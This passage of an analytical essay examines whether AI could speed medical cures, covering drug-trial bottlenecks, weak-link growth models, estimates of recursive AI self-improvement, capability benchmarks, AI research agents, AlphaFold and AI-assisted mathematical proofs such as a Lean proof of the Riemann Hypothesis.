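The number of programmes can grow much more easily. Suppose hospitals have room to start trials of ten new drugs a year, and each drug spends eight years in trials, so ten finish every year. From 2028, AI systems supply 1,000 good candidates a year. If the hospitals can't expand, they still start only ten a year, and the other 990 candidates join a queue. If they expand tenfold in 2028, 100 drugs will eventually finish every year, but each will still take eight years, so the first of the extra drugs will finish their trials in 2036.

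For someone waiting for a treatment for a particular disease, parallel trials may help more than this suggests. If four candidates fail before the fifth works, a company that tests them one after another, at eight years each, has its drug after 40 years. A company that tests all five together has it after eight, even though no trial is any shorter. This is probably the strongest argument for Amodei's view that experiments needn't prevent a large speed-up. The example overstates the benefit a little, because failing trials often stop early and because researchers often choose the fifth candidate using what they learned from the first four.

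Better thinking could also produce better drug candidates for the trials. If it raised the success rate from one candidate in ten to five in ten, trials at the same hospitals would yield five times as many drugs. The simple rule leaves this out because it assumes that better work at earlier steps can't improve the results of later ones.

### More code, but not many more releases

Programming offers an early look at what happens when AI makes one kind of thinking much cheaper. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, without a corresponding rise in downloads. MIT Sloan reported their findings in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

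The two figures fit the weak-link model fairly well. Coding 2.8 times as fast would raise releases by 30 per cent if coding had been about 36 per cent of the work and everything else took as long as before. Even instant coding would then raise them by only about 56 per cent, unless AI also took over some of the reviewing, testing and deciding what to build.

This is only a rough fit, partly because 180 per cent is the top of a range. More activity also may not mean more useful code. If much of the extra code was worthless, later stages weren't holding it back, and the model isn't needed to explain the gap. Teams might also reorganise their work as they get used to the tools, so that releases catch up. The downloads suggest another limit, since people have only so much use for new software. Patients would be more eager for a cure, so this last result may not apply much to medicine.

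### The average of all fields

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, even though they recognize that experiments could slow everything down. One of their reasons is that overall progress is an average across fields, so it can be fast even when some fields are slow. They write that a century's worth of progress could come from mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation "even if there were no progress at all in medicine".

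That may be a good defence of their claim about technology as a whole, but it doesn't show that cures will come faster, because the argument would hold even if medicine made no progress. Someone could accept every step and still have no reason to expect a treatment for Alzheimer's disease by 2036. They themselves name drug development as a field where slow and expensive experiments would make progress less explosive.

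The average is also less dependable than it looks. When a field improves very quickly, its products become cheap, and people may spend less on them in total. Farming became so productive that it now makes up less than 1 per cent of American output, so another leap in farming would add little to the average. The paper acknowledges in a note that progress can't simply be added up this way.

Their other replies matter more for medicine. If thinking costs almost nothing, it becomes worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of researchers' time designing the best possible experiments and analysing every result. AI could reuse old data, and in some fields it could replace experiments with simulations. Companies would also have strong reasons to build more laboratories, run more experiments in parallel and eventually let robots run them. They add that a fixed lag of a few years would only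 delay the century of progress.

All this could shorten a drug programme, but MacAskill and Moorhouse don't estimate by how much. They support their tenfold allowance for physical obstacles with the formula in which thinking can replace laboratories. Their argument therefore can't persuade a sceptic who thinks that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.3, because at that value no amount of extra thinking would be enough. Under Jones and Tonetti's rule, research becomes only about 1.7 times as productive when 70 per cent of the research effort is infinitely productive and the laboratories are unchanged.

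### A slow explosion, and its critics

That calculation holds the set of automated tasks fixed, but in Jones and Tonetti's full model the set grows. Automation produces more ideas, which lead to better machines, which take over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti simulate the model in two ways, starting in 2020.

In one simulation, AI continues the pattern of past automation. Economic growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than under constant growth. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. The equations produce infinite income before 2060, unless people must always perform some essential tasks. If people must always do 5 per cent of tasks, perfect automation of the rest multiplies output by about 3.6,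 after which growth slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work likely to need people for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night.

These numbers are provisional. Jones and Tonetti's January draft put the gain in 2060 at 19 per cent, and the March version still carries a warning that the figures may change. To work out how much work machines had taken over since 1950, they asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far each was automated in a given year. They call this their "heroic measurement". One of their main findings is that machines improve faster than people across private business, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year. When they halve the automation rates, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

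Critics mostly accept that weak links exist but expect AI to remove them sooner than Jones does. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, compared with 13 per cent in Jones's fastest scenario in the version it discusses, because automation could come earlier than Jones allows for. According to a summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and colleagues have built a model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough. An AI that could do a scientist's whole job, as Amodei imagines, would remove many weak links at once, and neither past automation nor the computer industry is a good precedent for that.

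In slides for his essay, Jones writes that growth could "indeed explode — but slowly!", and that changes can still be very large even if they take 30 years instead of five. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) bases its title's more cautious conclusion on the same essay.

Slow economic growth wouldn't rule out cures, because economic output measures what people pay for a treatment, which can be a small part of what it is worth to them. A cheap pill that prevented Alzheimer's disease would greatly improve millions of lives, but it might lower measured output at first because families would no longer pay for years of nursing care.

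## AI research done by AI, and whether capability rises suddenly

Premise 2 is that AI will become able to do research across fields within a few years. Many people who believe it expect AI to do much of the work of getting there, by designing better AI. This argument dates from the 1960s. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; usually dated 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. The British statistician Irving John Good meant a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

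That conclusion also depends on how long each machine takes to design the next. If the first takes a year and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, the fourth successor arrives after 15 years and the fifth after 31. Each machine is better than its designer, but capability doesn't rise suddenly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, later restated the question in terms of returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much a mind gains by using its extra thinking to improve its own thinking. Economists have since estimated that return.

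### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

The number, r, is easiest to explain for the software feedback loop, which leaves out new chips. Software efficiency means how much AI work of a given quality a fixed set of chips can do. r is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input, meaning all the research ever done on the software, doubles once.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips. Each time efficiency doubles, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before.

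If r is 1.2, the next doubling needs about 1.78 times as much research as the last one. A workforce twice as large finishes it in 89% of the time, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, the next doubling needs 2.69 times as much research and takes the doubled workforce 35% longer, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time.

Small differences in r greatly change how long progress takes. If the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months, then ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, take about three years if r is 1.2, five years if it is 1, and almost 27 years if it is 0.7. With r fixed at 1.2, the equation gives infinite efficiency after about four and a half years. That can't happen, because any calculation needs some computing power, so r has to fall eventually. Nobody knows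 how much efficiency would improve before it does.

### What the estimates of r rest on

The economist Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors calculate r from two growth rates in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. When research effort and software efficiency both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. They assume that effort has roughly tripled each year, because staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. They also assume that efficiency has tripled each year, which puts r at the boundary value of 1.

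For technology as a whole, the values that MacAskill and Moorhouse use give an r of only about 0.31, so returns to research have been unusually high for AI software. But the efficiency figure is uncertain. Researchers estimate it from how much less computing power a newer model needs to match an older one, and their estimates vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues found slower progress in small models than in the largest ones. Ho and colleagues measured pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, while Whitfill and colleagues, and Ho in a later article, tried to cover every stage.

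| Source of the estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | r, if research effort triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5 times | 0.37 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.83 |
| Ho and colleagues, pretraining | 3 times | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, all stages | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| Ho, all stages | 10 times | 2.1 |

The last column, which is simple division on a logarithmic scale, shows how little the evidence settles. The loop should die out if the second row is right, but the last row implies an explosion in capability once AI does all the research.

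### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers also train trial models to see which ideas work, and this takes a lot of computing power. Josh You of the research institute Epoch AI estimates that only about 10 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on the final training of released models, and the rest went on experiments. The estimates of r count this computing power as part of research effort, but a software loop on fixed chips increases only the thinking that goes into research, while the computing power available for experiments stays the same.

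Suppose a formula for research effort multiplies thinking by computing power and gives each half the weight. Doubling the thinking raises effort by only 41 per cent, and progress accelerates only if r is above 2. If thinking has a third of the weight, r has to be above 3. If computing power is a bottleneck, even a very high r may not be enough.

The best reply is that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. A method that halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability lets researchers run twice as many trials on models of that ability. If those trials are informative enough, the original condition applies again and r only has to be above 1.

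Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that small trials often can't predict what happens in large models, because many improvements help mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping altogether once they get ahead of the computing power available for training. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure directly how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but their results were inconclusive.

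The number of chips won't stay fixed. Companies can use the money they earn from better AI to buy more chips, although that loop is slower because it requires building factories, data centres and power stations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in 2025 that the largest training runs could still grow about 10,000-fold before they reached limits on power and other inputs. Local opposition could slow that growth. It led American developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

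### What the public measurements show

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (January 2026) put this length, called the time horizon, at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

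Soon afterward, models reached the limit of what the test can measure reliably. METR's figure for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", but *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. The chart shows a real acceleration after 2023, but it therefore can't show whether progress sped up again during 2026. A model with a 16-hour horizon also fails half of the tasks that take a person that long, and instructions and marks of success are less clear in a real job, so the figure doesn't mean that the model can replace someone for two working days.

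The Epoch Capabilities Index has no such ceiling yet. Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale to compare models that took different tests. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had risen about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, a rise of about 16 points a year.

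Progress clearly sped up once, in 2024, and was steady afterwards. During the steady period, AI systems took over a lot of programming inside AI companies, and a strong feedback loop should have made the line steeper. But the loop could have been speeding up research while the research got harder, so that the two effects cancelled out. A straight line on the index also needn't mean that useful ability grows steadily, because nobody knows whether going from 160 to 167 takes as much extra ability as going from 130 to 137.

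More money and chips alone can make AI progress fast, even if that progress doesn't feed on itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the difference with a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for infections. Progress feeds on itself if the number is above 1, meaning that each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size in later rounds of development. An outbreak can cross that threshold while there are still few cases, and AI research could likewise become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate.

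### Signs of the loop inside the companies

Anthropic publishes an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude models lead under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share at 26 per cent in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. It also reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

These two findings are consistent. By the simple rule for weak links, making 26 per cent of the work instant would make the whole only about 1.35 times as fast. This estimate is rough, because Claude also helps with work that people lead. The index also deserves some caution, because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It measures who leads the work, which can change quickly without the research getting much faster or better.

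Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more people or chips. They calculate that, with r at 1, each additional point on Epoch's index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They roughly estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model that had no clear effect on productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, well below the 15 per cent required.

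They think fourfold is very likely too high, and METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, or about 2 to 4 per cent a point. The threshold is just as uncertain. With the highest r in the table, 2.1, the threshold drops from 15 per cent to about 7 or 8, and the engineers' 9 per cent would exceed it. Cunningham and colleagues also believe that the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

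Such an acceleration might be short. AI helps most with improvements that are easy to check, and some of those can yield only limited gains. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfecting it can at most double its speed. After those gains, progress would again depend on the parts of the work where AI helps less.

### Good engineering and poor judgment

An experiment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) suggests which parts those are. The researchers took the central question from each of two unpublished papers that human scientists had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new tables of data no longer resemble the data a model was built to handle. Since neither paper was public, an AI agent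 couldn't look up the answers.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and access to rented chips. People intervened to fix a software bug, grant an extra day and ask for a clearer rewrite. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers on the conference's scale, from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). One got a 2 and the other a 1.

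The agents handled the engineering surprisingly well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines without help. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. Their first hypotheses were also good, and resembled the ones the human authors had started with.

The agents struggled when those hypotheses ran into difficulty. The agent working on personalities had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly based on small or artificial tests. With about 110 hours left, it decided to write a paper arguing that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious faults in the drafts, and the human experts later found many of the same faults. The agents added caveats and narrowed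 their claims, but neither started again. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

The team repeated the second test with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's software for agents. This agent found a better dataset but used up its $3,000 in just over two days. Like the previous agent, it ran experiments too small to support its conclusions and contributed nothing new.

Kirgis and colleagues tested only two research questions. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in AI research. Still, the reviewers mostly objected to the agents' reasoning and choice of data, and those faults can't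 be blamed on the unspent budget.

The agents' weakness may also matter less for AI development than it seems. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much progress at the frontier depends on open-ended research rather than on improving scores that a computer can check. On well-defined optimisation problems, AI systems generally beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours to work. If the AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, companies could also use their verdicts to train better AI researchers. However, the reviewers were tested on two bad papers, which can't show whether they would recognise a good one.

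Cunningham and colleagues consider a "narrow" acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. In a narrow acceleration, AI would improve very quickly at software, mathematics and other work that computers can check, and much more slowly where success is hard to define or measure. Premise 2 could then come true for AI research years before it did for biology. But a narrow system might still discover a way to learn from very few examples, and progress would then spread to other fields.

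### Fast and slow forecasts

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60 per cent chance of an AI system that "could autonomously build its own successor" by the end of 2028. At the slow end, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Both medians are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

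The forecasts disagree less than their dates suggest, because they describe different systems. Clark is forecasting a system that can build its successor, while the institute is forecasting one that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, including those where tact, taste or long experience matters a lot. Clark and the slower forecasters could therefore both be right, even if his system arrives in 2028. Clark works for a company that benefits from high expectations, but the institute also says that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

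Neither forecast covers how suddenly capability will rise, but METR asked a more relevant question in a pilot survey published in August 2025. It asked how likely it was that growth in "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) would become three times as fast by 2029. The median expert answered 20 per cent and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. Most respondents therefore thought a sharp acceleration unlikely, but they answered before most of the progress described above.

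### A jump in use without a jump in ability

OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Its models did not become 100 times as capable in that time. The best models improve by about seven or eight points on Epoch's index every six months.

Steady improvement can produce a sudden jump because people start to delegate work once a system is reliable enough to be worth supervising. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, an agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time finishes the task in about 12 per cent of attempts, and checking its work probably takes longer than doing the task without it. At 99 per cent a step, it finishes in about 82 per cent of attempts. The rise in Anthropic's index from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent may be partly a jump of this kind.

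For people waiting for a cure, a sudden increase in laboratories' use of AI could matter as much as a sudden increase in its ability, because research speeds up only when laboratories give AI the work. But AI's ability can rise for years with little effect on output. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 business executives for a 2026 paper, and about nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

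## Protein structure and hard mathematics, two problems that fell quickly

Most companies have yet to notice a gain from AI, but two fields of research have already seen something close to an inflection point. In 2020 a computer program began to predict the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. In mathematics, AI systems first solved a fairly well-known open problem in May 2026 and proved the most famous one exactly six months later, in November, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The two problems share several properties, and the case for sudden cures depends on how many of those properties diseases also have.

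### From a chain of amino acids to a shape

A protein is a chain, usually of a few hundred amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can attach to and so what it does. By the 1960s biochemists had shown that some proteins fold up correctly again after chemicals have unravelled them, so the order of the amino acids must contain enough information to predict the shape. But there are too many possible shapes to try them all. If each link in a chain of 100 could take only three positions, there would be 3^100 arrangements, or about 5 × 10^47.

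Laboratories measured shapes instead, usually by growing a crystal of the protein and firing X-rays at it, or freezing the protein and photographing it under an electron microscope. A doctoral student can spend most of their twenties just keeping a handful of proteins isolated long enough to photograph them, according to an essay in Transformer, a publication about AI.

Since 1994 researchers have tested prediction methods in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), held every two years. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have just measured, or are about to measure, but have not yet published, so teams cannot look up the answers and a program that has only memorised old structures gains little. Teams receive only the order of each protein's amino acids and predict its shape from that. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with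 the measurements.

The main score runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted shape over the measured one and calculate the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). The score is the average of the four percentages. If 70 per cent are within 1 ångström, 90 per cent within 2, 98 per cent within 4 and all of them within 8, the prediction scores 89.5. A score around 90 is roughly as good as a measurement, because two laboratories measuring the same protein also get slightly different results.

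For the hardest proteins, the best team's typical score was about 40 in 2016 and just under 60 in 2018, when DeepMind entered its first version of AlphaFold. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 scored 87 on the hardest proteins, and its median score for all the proteins tested was 92.4.

### What AlphaFold 2 had to learn from

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for related proteins in other species. These relatives have kept much the same shape over millions of years, even though many of their amino acids have changed. Suppose that in most species the 12th amino acid has a positive charge and the 87th a negative one, but wherever the 12th is negative, the 87th is positive. The two probably touch, even though they are 75 links apart on the chain, because changing only one would have spoiled the fit.

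A neural network combines many such hints to estimate which parts of the chain lie close together, then places every amino acid in space. It runs its answer through the same process several times to improve it, and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

The network learned to interpret the hints by training on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures that opened in 1971 with seven entries. Even at one year of a researcher's time each, the roughly 150,000 structures that Hassabis mentioned would represent 150,000 years of work. Journals began requiring scientists to deposit their structures in the archive in a standard format, so DeepMind could use the data without cleaning up thousands of private collections.

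In 1990 the archive held only a few hundred structures, so AlphaFold 2 would have had almost nothing to learn from. Thirty years later every team in the contest could download the whole archive, and AlphaFold 2 still beat the others by a wide margin. This fits premise 3, since better thinking made an enormous difference, but only after other people had collected the data. The same was true of Mojica's work on CRISPR.

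### What followed for biology and medicine

AlphaFold greatly increased the number of proteins whose shape biologists can use. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (2021), Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues at DeepMind wrote that measured structures covered 17 per cent of the amino acids in human proteins, and that AlphaFold could confidently predict the positions of 58 per cent. Much of the remainder is probably in stretches of protein that have no fixed shape.

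Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predicted protein structures directly with laboratory data in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2023). Many parts matched remarkably well, but some differed from the data even where AlphaFold's confidence was very high.

Predictions haven't put structural biologists out of work either. The Innovation Growth Lab, an innovation policy research group, estimated in 2025 that scientists using AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 per cent more new measured structures. A rough prediction often helps researchers interpret blurry laboratory data. Scientists who adopt a new tool early may be unusually productive anyway, so AlphaFold 2 may not account for the whole increase. Even the full increase is far smaller than the speed-up in prediction, from years to seconds.

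For medicines, the most direct evidence comes from early drug searches. Lyu and colleagues, in *AlphaFold2 structures guide prospective ligand discovery* (2024), searched huge libraries of molecules for ones that might attach to two proteins found in the brain. They searched once with AlphaFold's predicted structures and once with measured ones, then tested the most promising molecules in the laboratory. About the same proportion from each search worked, so the predicted structures were as useful as the measured ones, at least for these two proteins.

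But finding the structure is only an early step. If it used to take one year of a 12-year drug programme, removing that year makes the programme only 1.09 times as fast. The gain is larger for a protein whose structure nobody had managed to determine, since a company might never have started the programme without it. Transformer notes that no drug labelled as AI-discovered has yet reached the market.

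AlphaFold 2 also predicts less than biologists would like. It predicts a static structure, but many proteins work by changing shape. The structure doesn't show what the protein does in a living cell, whether blocking it would help a patient, or what else a drug might attach to. The essay in Transformer argues that perfect structures for every protein would barely help scientists understand why cancers spread.

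### From exam questions to open problems

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level maths problems compiled by Epoch AI, with answers that a computer can check. When it appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the original 50 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent of a corrected set of 43, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The model then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated.

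The two percentages come from different sets of problems, because Epoch AI dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Nobody can answer a faulty question correctly except by luck. If the same share of the original Tier 4 set was unanswerable, the 5 per cent becomes about 9 per cent of the sound problems, so the jump was real and very large.

Somebody already knew the answers to those problems. To test AI systems on questions that nobody had answered, Epoch AI used problems from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed many hundreds of them before his death in 1996. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of them, chose 68 that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered the most difficult and interesting. A solution to any of them would be worth a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. Five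 models each had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the others solved none.

In the same month, the same model scored 97.6 per cent on one hard test and 3 per cent on another. Part of the difference is that Bloom could choose only from unsolved problems, and people had been setting AI systems to work on Erdős's problems for more than a year, so many of the easier ones had already been solved. The models also had to write each proof in a form that a computer could check, which can take a huge amount of work. An earlier AI proof about an Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in code.

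Bigger budgets and repeated attempts raised Astra's total to five solved problems. It solved one in all six attempts, once for $47, and another in one of three attempts. Each successful attempt cost at most $1,384, but Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on the whole effort, or about $44,000 per solved problem, because many attempts failed.

The figure of two was soon out of date. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release earlier that month.

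### How a computer checks a proof

Most of these claims would be very hard to assess without Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician first defines an even number as one that equals some whole number added to itself. If the two numbers are m + m and n + n, their sum is (m + n) + (m + n), which fits the definition. Lean accepts this only if the proof also gives the rules that allow the terms to be reordered. A fairly small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules, from a few axioms or from theorems already proved. The check is mechanical, so it works the same way no matter who or what wrote the proof.

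On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some that are easy to find, all have a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathematicians use these zeros to study how prime numbers are distributed.

Volunteers checked it in about a day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the four things they had to establish.

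- The formal statement really is the Riemann Hypothesis. Experts had vetted it beforehand in Mathlib, a public library of mathematics written in Lean.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors.
- The code proves that statement and not an easier one that resembles it. Two separate tools compared them and found them identical.
- The proof is valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

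Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that his own check also found no errors. If the proof is false, several independent programs must all have flaws that let it pass. But the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each of seven "Millennium" problems, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

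Understanding the proof is taking longer than checking it. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but the guide still depends on thirteen hypotheses it doesn't prove. On 25 November a team at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of the Lean proof in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. It passed the same kinds of checks.

Lean also can't check whether a result is new or important. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found existing solutions that Bloom had missed (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten further results with Lean proofs. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used other mathematicians' recent ideas without proper credit.

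### Which of OpenAI's results have held up

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. A company representative said it had released about half of the results without full verification (Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*). About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version at the time of Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). For the rest, readers have to rely on experts to check the papers, some of which are almost unreadable. One mathematician said that if he had received one of them as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin" (Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians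 in shock* (2026)).

Alpöge's proof has settled at least one of the claims. OpenAI's model was said to have shown that Riemann's function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. That bound must hold if every relevant zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, even if the argument in OpenAI's manuscript is unsound.

Outsiders have also scrutinized two of OpenAI's results on Millennium problems. In September the company released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down within a finite time. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. In November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger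 solution of their own.

The other result concerns Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces. The prize problem has two parts, and OpenAI claims to have solved only the first, which is to show that the theory rests on firm mathematical foundations. Five physicists whom the company brought in confirmed on 10 November that the Lean code matched that part of the problem. They didn't claim to fully understand the model's 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not yet shared, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

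### Was thinking what these problems lacked?

The Yang–Mills result is unusually good evidence for premise 3. The proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, in a programme that was extremely complicated but had no obvious fatal obstacle. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the programme by the 1990s. If he is right, the proof was delayed some 30 years by a lack of skilled work, which AI then supplied. He guesses that the second part of the problem is still a long way from being solved because nobody has laid similar groundwork for it.

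It is harder to say how many years AI saved on the Riemann Hypothesis. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician at UCLA, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. But mathematicians are also examining a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and shared with colleagues months earlier. Another mathematician announced it within hours of Alpöge's proof. If Masullo's proof is correct, AI may have saved hardly any time.

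The speed surprised almost everyone. Superforecasters had put the chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year at 10 per cent, according to Understanding AI. That is a reason to be wary of confident predictions about what AI can't solve. It is weaker evidence about medicine, because the forecasters misjudged how soon AI could do the necessary thinking, and mathematics requires almost nothing else.

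### What made the two problems easy to attack

Both problems have a precise target, so an AI system never has to decide what counts as success. A protein's structure is a list of its atoms' positions, and a theorem is a statement that mathematicians can write down exactly.

Both problems also have a quick and reliable check. A computer can compare a predicted structure with a measured one in moments, and Lean can reject a bad proof without taking up any mathematician's time. With such a check, a system can fail most of the time and still be extremely useful. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each of the 372 groups of results answers one of them, the model produced a result worth publishing for roughly one problem in eleven. The failures used only computing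 time. A company that tested eleven drugs in patients to find one that worked would spend years and a great deal of money, and might harm some of the patients.

The remaining condition is that data is plentiful or that no new data is needed. AlphaFold 2 could learn from the many structures in the Protein Data Bank. Mathematics doesn't require measurements. AI systems do learn from existing mathematics, but they can get more practice by attempting new proofs and checking them with Lean.

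Two successes can't prove that all three conditions are necessary. AI systems also write useful summaries and give useful advice, although neither task has an exact target or a reliable check. But progress on such tasks has been more gradual, and people have found it harder to agree on how good the results are. The research agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues showed the same weakness, running experiments well but judging poorly which ideas were worth pursuing.

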